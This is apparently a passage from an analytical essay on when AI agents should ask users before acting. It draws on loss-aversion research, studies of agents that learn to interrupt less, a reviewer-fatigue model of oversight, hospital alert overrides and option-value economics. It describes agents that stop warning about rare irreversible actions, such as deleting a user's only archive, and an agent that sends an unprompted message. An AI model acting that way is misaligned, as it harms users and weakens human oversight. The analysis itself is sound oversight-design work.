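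In *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, Zeif and Yechiam (2022) argue that some common methods exaggerate loss aversion (λ). For example, many experiments offer possible losses that are mostly smaller than the possible gain, so someone who answers at random appears loss-averse. When Zeif and Yechiam balanced the amounts and showed them in random order, 64% of people accepted a 50–50 bet to win or lose $10. About half accepted at $20, and about a third at $40 and at $100. Average λ was 1.16 for losses of around $40 and 1.54 for those of around $100.

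Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, disagree that loss aversion disappears at small stakes. Whether people accept a 50-50 bet depends on how they weigh probabilities as well as on loss aversion, so they used a longer series of questions to measure the two separately. In their main measure, with known odds, the median loss aversion coefficient (λ) was 1.24 for amounts around €10 and 1.35 for amounts 200 times larger, a difference that was not statistically significant.

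Both results are limited by their reliance on hypothetical money. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon used only hypothetical money, and Zeif and Yechiam used real money only for a bet with a $6 gain, which most people accepted. If people underestimate how cautious they would be with large real sums, both studies may understate loss aversion (λ) for large losses.

How loss-averse people appear also depends on how the choice is presented. Zeif and Yechiam found more loss aversion when people had to "accept" or "reject" a bet than when they chose between the bet and nothing. *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* (Ert and Erev, 2013) also lists presenting the safe option as the status quo among the conditions that make people look loss-averse. A permission prompt has both features, since the user accepts or refuses a change to the current state of their files. An agent therefore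 can't use a λ estimated from laboratory choices between two lotteries. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025), which combined 812 estimates of attitudes to risk, likewise finds that the results depend on how researchers measure those attitudes.

This dispute matters less than it seems for most decisions about when to ask. Suppose an agent learns from small losses that λ is 1 and sets L at 100 interruptions, but λ for a loss of that size is 1.54. The correct L is then 154, and the largest acceptable chance of a mistake falls from 1% to 0.65%. By comparison, an agent that can't tell a folder of drafts from a company's only records can misjudge L by a factor of thousands.

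### After hundreds of harmless approvals

In the experiments described so far, the experimenter stated the odds. A user who approves an agent's actions usually has to learn the odds from past outcomes, and people treat rare events differently when they learn about them this way.

*Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* describes a choice between £1 for certain and a 10% chance of £10. Most people who read about the options prefer the gamble, but most who learn the payoffs by drawing repeatedly from each option prefer the sure £1. People act as if the 10% chance were bigger than it is when they read about it, and smaller than it is when they experience it. This pattern, which Ralph Hertwig and colleagues brought to wide attention in 2004, also applies to rare losses.

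*Aberrant decision-making as a risk factor for falls in aging* summarises two main explanations. People may have drawn too few times to see the rare event, or they may give more weight to what happened recently, which is usually something common. Both apply to a user with a long run of approvals. The user's own experience, like the approval record, may not include the rare disaster, and if it does, hundreds of harmless approvals may have followed it.

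*Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (2023) tested how rarity and extremity together affect people's choices. People gave too little weight to rare outcomes and extra weight to extreme ones, but rarity had a considerably larger effect. They still underweighted outcomes that were both rare and extreme, though less than rare outcomes that were not extreme.

People take different risks when they read the odds than when they learn them from experience, and the rarity of some outcomes doesn't fully explain the difference. Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, found it even when both outcomes of the risky option were equally likely. Those who read the odds took more risks with losses than with gains, and those who learned from experience did the reverse. An agent therefore can't correct for the difference just by adding missing disasters to the record.

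*A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* describes several versions of this task that experimenters use. In one, people draw freely before making a single choice that counts. In another, every draw counts and people see only the result of the option they chose. Approving an agent's actions is closer to the second. A user who refuses a command never learns whether it would have done harm, and a user who allows it may not notice harm that appears later.

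An agent that ignores all this will underestimate L. Suppose an action saves the user the equivalent of two interruptions but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying a file worth 5,000. The expected loss is 5, so the user would refuse if they weighed the odds correctly. But after many harmless approvals, they act as if the chance were 1 in 10,000, so the expected loss seems to be 0.5 and they approve. If the agent knows the true odds and assumes the user does too, it concludes that the file must be worth less than 2,000, since the user would otherwise have refused. It then applies that estimate to other files.

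This user is paying attention and has a stable view of what the file is worth. The approval is misleading only because the user and the agent have different estimates of how likely the danger is.

Prompts that state the odds would avoid this mistake but could lead users to give rare harms too much weight. *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience* contrasts parents who read about a vaccine's rare side effects, and may worry too much, with doctors who have given it many times and may worry too little. Similarly, a user who reads "1 in 1,000 chance of permanent loss" might refuse an action they would have approved from experience. The agent can't assume that either answer is the user's real preference, so it should at least record the prompt's description of the risk.

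### How far gambles resemble approvals

These experiments are good evidence that a person's choices at low stakes don't determine their choices at high stakes. They are much weaker evidence about how much an agent's user would change their choices as stakes rise, because approving an action differs from choosing a lottery in several ways.

Most of the real gambles, including Holt and Laury's lotteries and the Nairobi experiment, could not leave participants poorer, whereas a risky approval usually offers a small saving of time and a remote chance of a serious loss. The probabilities in the gambles were also 1% or more, while the dangers that matter most for an agent may come up once in thousands of actions. Although $400 was a lot of money in Nairobi, it is small compared with the value of a company's customer records. Money can also be replaced, unlike someone's only copy of their family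 photographs.

The closest practical test would have people supervise an agent with their own money at stake. Researchers could pay participants long before the experiment, so that they thought of the money as theirs. In each approval prompt, the agent would propose an action that would save time but risk losing some or all of the money. The possible losses would range from a few cents to the full amount, in random order to avoid the flaw in the 2002 lottery experiment. Half the participants would read the odds, and the other half would learn them from earlier outcomes.

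Running this in Nairobi would keep it affordable. Participants in the Allais experiment reported an average income of about $110 a month, so giving 300 people a month's income each would cost about $33,000.

The researchers would fit a utility function to each person's small decisions and use it to predict their large ones. They would compare its accuracy on large decisions with its accuracy on further small ones, and with the accuracy of predictions based on the same person's imagined large choices. If the function predicted large decisions as well as small ones, that would strongly support using one set of learned preferences at all stakes, at least for money. If everyone became more cautious by about the same factor, a designer could correct for it by raising L. But if some people became far more cautious and others hardly changed, no general correction would work, and the agent would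 have to ask each user about large losses directly.

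## Whether an agent that learns to interrupt less stops warning of rare dangers

An agent that learns from its user also learns how the user feels about being interrupted. Most users give it plenty of evidence that they want fewer prompts, such as approving requests within a second or replying "just do it". If the agent responds by asking less about everything, it may also stop asking about the rare action that would cause a large, irreversible loss.

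Hardly anyone objects to an agent asking fewer pointless questions, but people disagree about whether a system can learn this from a user's reactions without dropping warnings the user would have wanted.

### How irritation becomes a rule

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns from developers in two ways. It saves their corrections and instructions as short notes and adds the relevant ones to its prompt in later tasks. It also uses their approvals and refusals to train a small statistical model that scores each proposed action. The model uses 13 features, including the size of the change, how much of the project it could affect, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar changes. The agent becomes less likely to ask about a file after five approvals for that file, and more likely to ask after three refusals.

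In the researchers' demonstration, an action that scores above 0.90 runs silently. An action between 0.20 and 0.90 also runs, but Hedwig lists it for the developer to inspect afterwards. Only an action below 0.20 waits for an answer. If the score is read as the chance that the developer wants the action, running an action that scores 0.20 makes sense only if a mistake is at most 1.25 times as bad as an interruption. That may be true of an edit the developer can reverse during the inspection, but the developer can't undo a permanent deletion at that point.

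If a developer has approved at least 90% of requests, Hedwig also records that they prefer fewer check-ins and lets low-risk plans go ahead without review. Claude Code users as a group would pass that threshold, since they approve 97% of prompts. So would a careful user who reads every request and refuses only the dangerous ones. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, that user approves 99.9% of them. One of the invented developers in the researchers' test approved 19 of 20 requests and refused only an extreme change to many files at once. Hedwig recorded that this developer prefers fewer check-ins, although the refusal suggests they also want to be asked about drastic changes.

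Shukla and colleagues limit this risk with fixed rules that the software checks before the learned score. For example, a developer can forbid any change to the files of a live service, and no number of approvals will override the ban. Signs of high risk, such as a security-sensitive file, also stop Hedwig from skipping plan review. When no rule or risk sign covers a danger, whether Hedwig interrupts still depends on the score, which doesn't yet take reversibility into account.

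The test of Hedwig covered 11 routine changes to a small program. After training on a cautious developer's decisions, Hedwig checked in six times, including all four times that a language model judge considered necessary. After training on a permissive developer's decisions, it checked in four times, though the judge considered none of these necessary. So it learned to ask less but kept some caution. However, the decisions were synthetic, each condition ran only once, and none of the changes posed a rare danger. A study with real users has not yet been done.

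### What irritation should change

A user's irritation is evidence about c, the burden of one interruption, but only weak evidence about L, the loss from a mistake. If the agent estimates the two separately, learning that the user hates interruptions will affect small and large decisions very differently.

Suppose the agent's estimate of c rises from 1 to 10, and its only evidence is an error-free record. For an action with L = 40, the escalation threshold, 1 − c/L, falls from 0.975 to 0.75, and the number of similar actions the agent needs to be 95% sure of meeting it falls from about 120 to 11. For L = 100,000, the threshold falls from 0.99999 to 0.9999, and the number of actions needed falls from about 300,000 to 30,000. The agent soon stops asking about the small action, as the user wanted, but an approval record of ordinary length still can't justify taking the large one without asking.

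The acceptable chance of disaster rises tenfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. This is correct if an interruption really is ten times as burdensome as the agent first thought. If the agent has misread the user and c is still 1, it will sometimes act when it should have asked, but only when the expected loss is below 10. Each of these decisions is therefore at most 9 worse than asking, in expectation, however large L is. These losses can add up over thousands of decisions, so a designer might still cap c.

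This protection disappears if the agent learns something cruder than c. The table compares three things it might learn from the same complaints.

| What the agent learns | Threshold for L = 40 | Threshold for L = 100,000 | Largest expected loss from acting when L = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c is 10, with L estimated separately | 0.75 | 0.9999 | 10 |
| Act whenever confidence is above 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 25,000 |
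| Don't ask | None | None | 100,000 |

The agents in the first two rows behave identically on actions with L = 40, so it's impossible to tell from a record of such actions which one a user has. Only the ratio of c to L can be inferred from the record. A user who wants the agent to act at 80% confidence might have c = 10 and L = 40, or c = 1 and L = 4. The difference doesn't matter for routine work, but it is a mistake to apply the same ratio to an action with a far larger L.

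An agent that predicts the chance of approval can make a similar mistake. If an irritated user approves requests just to make them go away, the predicted chance rises even though the user's view of the actions hasn't changed. The error can spread to other actions that the system treats as similar. A note such as "the user doesn't like to be asked" is worse, because it contains no number to weigh against the stakes.

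### Preferences that spill into other contexts

*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemPABench, a benchmark for testing how well agents learn such preferences. A language model plays four users based on television characters, with the names and places changed. Each user has 14 preferences about how the agent should behave, with separate settings for work and personal life. One preference is how much the agent may do without asking. On the strictest setting, the agent asks before every draft, change to a record or outgoing message. On the middle setting, it handles drafts and routine records alone. On the loosest, it does everything alone and reports afterwards.

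Each user went through 99 sessions covering four months. The users never stated the settings they wanted, so the agent had to infer them from complaints and other reactions. In five sessions, the user changed a preference because of something the agent had done. The researchers tested four models with four kinds of memory, then compared the settings the agents chose with the ones the users wanted.

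Most of the memory systems hardly helped. Agents without memory chose correctly 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random choice. Three systems that search past conversations for relevant passages scored about 50%. Only file-based memory, in which a model condenses old conversations into a file that the agent rereads, showed a clear improvement, scoring 59.2%. Five of the preferences concern initiative, including autonomy and whether to contact the user unprompted. On these, file-based memory averaged about 59%, compared with 45% for no memory and 47% for random choice.

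File-based memory also led agents to apply preferences too widely. When a user wanted different settings at work and at home, agents with this memory applied one context's setting to both in 26.9% of cases, compared with 6.0% for agents without memory. For example, one user asked in a personal session to deal with one task at a time, but wanted everything handled together at work. The memory file listed the personal preference as a general rule and a later correction from work as a narrow exception, so most of the models applied the general rule at work too.

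The same could happen to "stop asking me about calendar entries" if the summary keeps the request to stop asking but omits that it was only about calendar entries. But the 26.9% covers all 14 preferences, including tone and level of detail, so it doesn't estimate how often a preference for fewer confirmations is applied too broadly. The benchmark also scores only whether the agent chose the right setting, so a wrong tone counts as much as an unauthorised message.

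Search-based memory can also fail by retrieving an agent's past action without the user's objection to it. In one case that Li and colleagues examined, the agent had sent an unprompted reminder and the user had objected. One system later retrieved only the reminder, and the agent chose to contact the user again. An agent could thus mistake something it did without permission for a precedent.

Forgetting doesn't necessarily make an agent cautious either. Without any memory, two of the four models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B, chose the loosest autonomy setting more often than any other. When given the correct settings directly, the models chose correctly in both contexts 99.5% of the time. The agents could follow a preference when they had it, so their mistakes came mostly from failing to learn it from the user's reactions or to recall it.

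Not all of the users' complaints were about being asked too much. Li and colleagues reviewed the simulated users' messages and found 21 sentences that turned a complaint into a general request. In 17 of these, the user told the agent to check before sending a message to someone else.

### Why the agent doesn't notice its mistake

An agent soon learns if it asks too often, because users can complain about each unnecessary prompt. But once it stops asking about some kind of action, it gets no feedback to correct the estimate that led it to stop. Ou uses this to explain why random questions taught the simulated system at least as much as targeted ones.

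Hedwig's design has the same gap, because its model updates after a developer makes a decision, and actions that run silently don't require one. Developers can read the summary afterwards and withdraw the agent's freedom for one topic, such as changes to a program's public interface, without erasing everything else it has learned. This works if they notice the problem in time. If a system also counted every action nobody objected to as an approval, its confidence would keep growing without new evidence.

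A user may not complain about an irreversible action until after the loss. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the agent takes 50 actions a day, the first dangerous one will come after about 200 days on average. Until then, an agent that has wrongly stopped asking looks the same as one that has learned what its user wants.

An agent may not learn much even from a bad outcome. When a preference changed during MemPABench, agents with file-based memory chose correctly both before and after the change in only 25.4% of cases, compared with 11.2% for agents without memory.

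### When more requests make oversight worse

Those who want agents to ask less can reply that too many prompts also hide dangers, because a tired reviewer approves them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which should be approved by a person first or blocked outright. A program gives each action a risk score and sends those above a cut-off to a reviewer. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action falls as requests accumulate:

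r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where n is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every danger among the first 25 requests, half of them by the 50th request, and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

If an agent sends few actions for review, it takes some dangerous ones unreviewed, but if it sends many, the reviewer gets tired and misses dangerous ones. The best cut-off for requesting review is somewhere in between.

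| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangers let through at that share | Dangers let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking about everything is therefore worse than asking selectively, at least in this model. The improvement comes from leaving out the requests with the lowest risk scores, so that the reviewer reaches the dangerous ones while still fresh. Leaving out requests at random would make things worse, because even a tired reviewer would catch some of the dangers in the omitted requests. By the same formula, with a capacity of 25 and the dangers spread evenly, a reviewer who sees all 125 actions catches nearly half of the dangers, while one who sees a random half of the actions catches fewer than 40%.

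Turan's result therefore supports fewer prompts about low-risk actions, but not fewer prompts in general. It also depends on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed rather than measured. In the model, a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, whereas Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command only about 17% of the time even early in a session. The risk scores were also poor. Because the program couldn't reliably separate safe actions from dangerous ones, sending almost everything to a reviewer who never tired would minimize Turan's assumed costs. An agent that can't separate them can't reliably choose which prompts to drop either.

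### Where people want to be asked

How much a prompt annoys someone also depends on when it comes. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Participants checked the work only at the end in one version, while in the other an algorithm added checks along the way to minimise the total time people would spend checking, finding mistakes and waiting for the agent to redo its work.

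Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the added checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. With the checks, tasks took an average of 229 seconds instead of 265, a saving of 13.5%. The checks saved about 29% of the time when the agent made its mistake early, but lengthened the task by 4.5% when the mistake came late. In Shukla and colleagues' survey of 21 software engineers, 11 likewise wanted to be consulted at key milestones.

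People who complain about constant prompts may therefore object to their timing, in which case an agent that concludes they dislike being asked has learned the wrong thing. The burden, c, is lower when a question comes at a natural break and the user has only a few steps to review. In this experiment, each check took 38% less time when people had several short checks instead of one long check at the end. Zhou and colleagues didn't test a version with a check after every step, so their results don't show how many checks would be too many.

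The algorithm counts only time, so it would not protect anyone from a rare disaster. With the researchers' accuracy figures, an agent would fail about two-thirds of its tasks, which made frequent checks worthwhile. If an agent instead failed once in 10,000 steps, a 20-step task would fail about 0.2% of the time. At 20 seconds a step, redoing the task would take 400 seconds, so checks along the way would save less than a second on average. The algorithm would leave them out, even if one of the steps permanently deleted a database.

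Zhou and colleagues expect the schedule to include fewer checks as an agent proves reliable, and suggest counting money, emotional harm and risk as well as time. They also propose studying checks that are mandatory for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. Participants also said they wanted more checks for important tasks, such as planning a trip, than for adding groceries to a cart.

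### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have decades of experience with warnings that interrupt people. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn of an allergy, a dangerous combination with another drug or a wrong dose, and the doctor can usually override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reports an average override rate of 79.8% for warnings about drug combinations.

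Many of these overrides were right. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. But you can't tell which ones from the override rate. In one of those studies, Nanji and colleagues found that doctors overrode 77.4% of allergy alerts and 78.0% of alerts about patients with kidney problems. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. A system that learned from override rates would treat the two kinds of alert as equally unwanted and silence both.

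One of the most common reasons doctors gave for overrides was that the patient had tolerated the drug before. An agent makes the same inference from a run of harmless approvals. Past tolerance is often a good reason, but it is a weaker one when the patient's condition has changed. All five of the reviewed studies that looked at harm from drugs found more of it after inappropriate overrides.

Removing some alerts is not enough to restore attention to the rest. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a hospital in Baltimore that stopped showing warnings about moderately dangerous drug combinations and kept the severe ones. The share of prescriptions that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Among prescriptions with a single alert, staff accepted 3.9% of the warnings about drug combinations, up from 2.1%. This increase may not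 reflect better attention, because the earlier figure includes the moderate warnings, which staff may always have accepted less often. Acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

The change still had some value. If attention to severe warnings stayed the same, it removed about 14,800 interruptions over five months and about 220 warnings that staff would have accepted, or 66 interruptions for each accepted warning. That was worthwhile if the average lost warning would have prevented less harm than 66 interruptions cause, but not if a few of the lost warnings would have saved a life.

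The effect may have been weak partly because every alert appeared in the same window, with the same type and colours. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish between fatigue from having too much to process and fatigue from seeing the same alert repeatedly. Cutting the number of alerts addresses the first, but staff who have learned to dismiss a familiar window may keep dismissing it.

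Making serious warnings distinct may work better. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared a hospital that graded its alerts by severity with one that didn't. Staff accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the first hospital and 34% at the second. The grading alone may not explain the difference, because staff would also have accepted every alert if the software didn't let them continue past the warning.

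A severity label doesn't help if most of the warnings that carry it are false alarms. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at one hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts marked "very severe". When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One pair of drug types caused almost half of all the alerts.

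The comparison with agents is imperfect because doctors are trained to recognise the dangers and the alerts concern their own decisions, whereas an agent's user may know little about the command it proposes. But the hospital studies, unlike any of the agent experiments, concern real warnings with real consequences. Some hospitals have also tried software that learns from each doctor's responses which alerts to suppress. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that single-site studies have shown this to be feasible, which falls well short of showing that it is safe.

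### Keeping the rare warnings

The simplest remedy is to let complaints and quick approvals change only c, the user's dislike of interruptions. The agent can then interrupt less about newsletters and still warn about risks to databases. People who want one set of preferences for all stakes can accept this, since a dislike of interruptions is itself a preference. But the agent has to learn L, the loss from a mistake, from another source. If it thinks a database is worth no more than a draft, estimating c separately won't correct that error.

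A designer can also limit where a "do not ask" preference applies. The agent would store the preference with the context and range of stakes in which the user expressed it, and would ask again outside those limits. This is easier than estimating L exactly, because the agent only has to recognise that an action is far more serious than the ones the user complained about. In Hedwig's demonstration, the developer set such a limit unprompted, asking the agent to interrupt less over low-risk internal changes but to keep checking in about changes to security and a few other areas.

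The drawback is that users have to repeat themselves. In MemPABench, 38 of the 56 combinations of user and preference had the same setting at work and at home, so carrying a preference over would have been right 68% of the time. If that were typical of "do not ask" preferences, an agent should carry one over to a new context only when a mistake would be less than about three times as bad as an interruption. It could then choose the tone of a note without asking, but would still need to ask before sending a message to a client.

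Occasional random checks break the feedback loop for routine work. Suppose an agent can take 50 actions a day without asking, but asks the user about a random 2% of them, or one a day. If the user has begun to object to one in five of these actions, the agent has a 95% chance of getting a refusal within two weeks, provided the user reads the prompts. The same checks are nearly useless for rare dangers. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the agent would ask about a dangerous action once in 27 years on average, and would take about 49 other dangerous actions in that time without asking. A designer could have the agent check serious actions far more often than routine ones, but the agent would already have to know which actions are serious.

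Another option is to reserve some of the user's attention for serious warnings. The agent might have one daily allowance for routine questions and a separate one for warnings about high-stakes actions. The hospital evidence suggests that these warnings should look different from ordinary prompts and that most of them should be right. If the agent has used up its serious warnings, it should wait, because a limit on interruptions isn't permission to act without an answer. If waiting would itself do harm, the agent should exceed the allowance.

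Of these remedies, random checks depend least on the agent's judgement, but they also help least with rare dangers. The other three fail if the agent mistakes a dangerous action for a routine one. It would then count a command that deletes the only copy of an archive towards the routine allowance, treat it as covered by an old "do not ask", and assign it the same L as deleting a temporary file.

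## Whether expected utility already accounts for irreversibility

An agent may recognise a dangerous action and know how bad a mistake would be, but still go wrong if it doesn't account for the mistake being permanent. Li (2026) argues in *Metis AI*, a paper on digital tasks that resist automation, that expected-value optimisation has this flaw. In Li's view, an optimiser commits too early because it treats an irreversible decision as "a one-shot calculation rather than an evolving commitment". If Li is right, using one set of preferences at all stakes has a problem that better estimates of the user's utility would not fix.

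Li's argument relies on option value, the extra worth of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s to help decide whether to build on wild land, and it applies equally well to decisions about deleting files.

### Four ways to deal with an archive

Suppose an agent can delete an archive and save the user storage worth 10 interruptions, the same unit as before. There is a 5% chance that the user will need the archive later, in which case deleting it would do harm equal to 150 interruptions. Assume for now that the agent has these figures right.

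Deleting the archive permanently is worth 10 − 0.05 × 150 = 2.5 on average, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If those were the only options, the agent should delete it. But the agent can also ask the user first, which subtracts 1. If the user knows whether they will need the archive, the agent deletes it only in the 95% of cases where they won't, so asking is worth 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 on average.

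Now suppose the user could restore the archive after a deletion, at a cost of 5 and without keeping the saving. Deleting it without asking would then be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25.

| Action | If the user won't need the archive (95%) | If the user will need it (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete it permanently now | 10 | −140 | 2.5 |
| Ask first | 9 | −1 | 8.5 |
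| Delete it now, with recovery possible | 10 | −5 | 9.25 |

The agent should therefore ask before a permanent deletion but go ahead with a recoverable one. The user's preferences are the same in both cases, and the best action differs only because one deletion can't be undone.

The escalation threshold, 1 − c/L, gives the same answers. Compared with leaving the archive alone, a mistaken permanent deletion makes the user 140 worse off, so the agent needs to be 99.3% sure before it acts. A mistaken recoverable deletion makes them 5 worse off, so 80% is enough. The agent is 95% sure, so it should escalate the permanent deletion but can make the recoverable one itself.

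A user whose preferences never change might let an agent delete recoverable files without asking, but still want a prompt before a permanent deletion. An agent that has learned only that this user approves deletions will wrongly make permanent deletions without asking. It could handle both cases correctly if it had learned how much the user values the files and knew which deletions were permanent.

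### Where option value comes from

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop a natural area when its value is not yet known. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Both papers concluded that a planner who replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages, and ignores the chance of learning more, will make irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner is not averse to risk.

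For the archive, let K be the value of keeping it and D the value of deleting it. The option value is

E[max(K, D)] − max(E[K], E[D]),

where E means the average over what might happen. The first term is what the user gets on average if the agent finds out the facts and then picks the better option. The second is what they get if the agent has to pick on present information. With the archive, the first is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5 and the second is 2.5, so the option value is 7. It can never be negative, because someone who receives new information can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway.

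The 7 also equals the 5% chance of a mistake multiplied by the loss of 140 it would cause. In the off-switch game, the gain from asking is the same quantity, the expected damage that the user's refusal prevents.

Option value can matter even when the irreversible choice looks much better on average. In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) consider a partly hypothetical case about land in Mexico where a wild perennial relative of corn grows. They estimate the expected future benefits at $3.1 billion if the land is developed and $0.76 billion if it is preserved. The option value is still $328 million, because research might show that the plant is worth more than the development. A planner should develop the land now only if the immediate benefits of doing so exceed those of preserving it by more than the option value.

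*Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) applies similar reasoning to companies. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out their basic model, in which a firm can build a factory that makes one widget a year forever. Suppose the factory costs 1,000 and can't be resold, a widget sells for 100 this year, and from next year the price will be either 150 or 50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building now brings in 1,100 on average, a profit of 100. If the firm waits a year, it can see the new price first and build only if the price has risen, for a profit of 650 at that point. Allowing for the 50% chance and a year's interest, waiting is worth about 295. Building now is profitable, but the firm gives up the option to wait, which is worth more.

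### A positive option value is not always a reason to wait

In the archive example, the user answers immediately. If the user takes hours to reply, a job that needs the disk space may stall. Suppose that delay reduces the value of asking by 8, from 8.5 to 0.5. Deleting the archive without asking is still worth 2.5, so the agent should delete it.

The option value is still 7, though. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) explains why by distinguishing option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. Fisher and Hanemann describe option value as the value of information to someone who has not yet committed. It measures how much the agent gains from an answer if it waits, but doesn't settle whether it should wait. When delay reduces the payoff by 8, the best plan doesn't use the answer, so the information has no value in the decision as a whole.

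Option value is also easily confused with the net benefit of preserving something. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) respond to the economist A. Myrick Freeman's argument that option value could be negative by showing that he had calculated the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. They also quote Arrow and Fisher's statement that the irreversibility of an action "does not mean that it should not be undertaken". Irreversibility lowers the benefit of acting, and the decision-maker then weighs benefits against costs as usual.

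Economists still use the term "quasi-option value" in slightly different ways. Fisher argues that the environmental and investment versions are equivalent. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, cites later work by Christian Traeger that distinguishes the value of learning after postponing a decision from the net value of postponing it. In the original archive example, learning is worth 7, and asking adds a net 6 after subtracting the interruption.

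### When the prospect of learning favours caution

The OECD chapter lists three conditions for option value: the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and waiting brings information. Delaying even an irreversible action gains nothing if nobody will learn more by waiting.

Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result covers all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to delete an archive. For choices of degree, such as how much of an archive to delete today, *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a condition for determining whether the prospect of learning more later raises or lowers the best initial amount.

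Suppose the agent can delete any share of the archive now and decide about the rest later. Let n be its later estimate of the chance that the user will need the archive. Compared with leaving the whole decision until later, deleting everything now changes the outcome by

min(0, 10 − 150n).

If n turns out to be below 1/15, the agent would have deleted everything later anyway, so deleting it early gains nothing. If n turns out higher, the early deletion was a mistake. Plotted against n, the effect of deleting a little more now is flat and then slopes down, so it is concave. Under Epstein's condition, when the effect of committing a little more now is concave in later beliefs, someone who expects to learn more should commit the same amount now or less. If the effect is convex, they should commit the same amount or more.

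This is because learning spreads out the possible values of n. Without new information, n stays at 5% and the function equals 0. With a clear answer, n becomes either 0 or 1, and the function averages 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−140) = −7. The prospect of an answer therefore lowers the value of deleting the archive now by 7, which is the option value again.

The prospect of learning more does not always favour the reversible choice. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, discuss a saver who will later learn the return on an investment. Saving more now keeps more options open. But if the saver strongly prefers to spend similar amounts in each period, the prospect of learning can lead them to save less, because they expect to divide what remains more efficiently. Narain and colleagues consider this a special case and argue that the usual result,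 in which the prospect of learning favours keeping options open, holds widely. Under a simpler test in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the usual result holds if information is more valuable to someone who has kept more flexibility. The decision whether to delete an archive clearly meets this condition, because an agent that has already deleted the archive cannot act on later information that it should have been kept.

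It can also be hard to tell which choice is the flexible one. Narain and colleagues describe a firm that has to decide how many machines to buy before it learns the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. Buying few machines leaves the firm more flexible if workers can easily replace them, but buying many does if workers can't. An agent faces a similar problem when an archive is about to expire, because doing nothing lets it expire and the agent has to pay for renewal to keep the choice open. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, similarly describes precaution as paying a premium to preserve the status quo while learning more.

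Sometimes acting is the only way to learn. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of offshore oil, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to extract. The need to learn strengthens the case for some irreversible action, though perhaps only a small amount. An agent that wants to know how 10,000 customers will react to an announcement could email it to 50 of them first. It can't take those emails back, but a rule against every irreversible step would also prevent this small test. Deleting an archive is different, because the agent can usually find out whether the user needs it by asking.

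### Testing the claim in *Metis AI*

Li's claim is correct for an agent that compares only deletion and inaction. That agent gets 2.5 from deleting the archive and 0 from leaving it, so it deletes the archive and misses the 8.5 it could have gotten by asking. Arrow, Fisher and Henry identified this mistake.

Their remedy was still to maximise expected value, but over a fuller set of options. An agent that counts asking among its options chooses to ask, with no special term for irreversibility. The OECD chapter says its rule for decisions that allow waiting "is still based on expected values". It also quotes Freeman and colleagues, who note that someone already using the best step-by-step strategy has no reason to calculate option value.

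Li also reads Dixit and Pindyck as requiring a higher threshold for irreversible action, and considers this a contradiction for systems that maximise expected utility, but maximising expected utility produces that higher threshold. If the agent can only delete the archive or leave it, it should delete it when it is more than 93.3% sure that the user won't need it. If it can also ask, it has to be 99.3% sure. The threshold rises because deleting the archive without asking gives up the valuable option of asking first.

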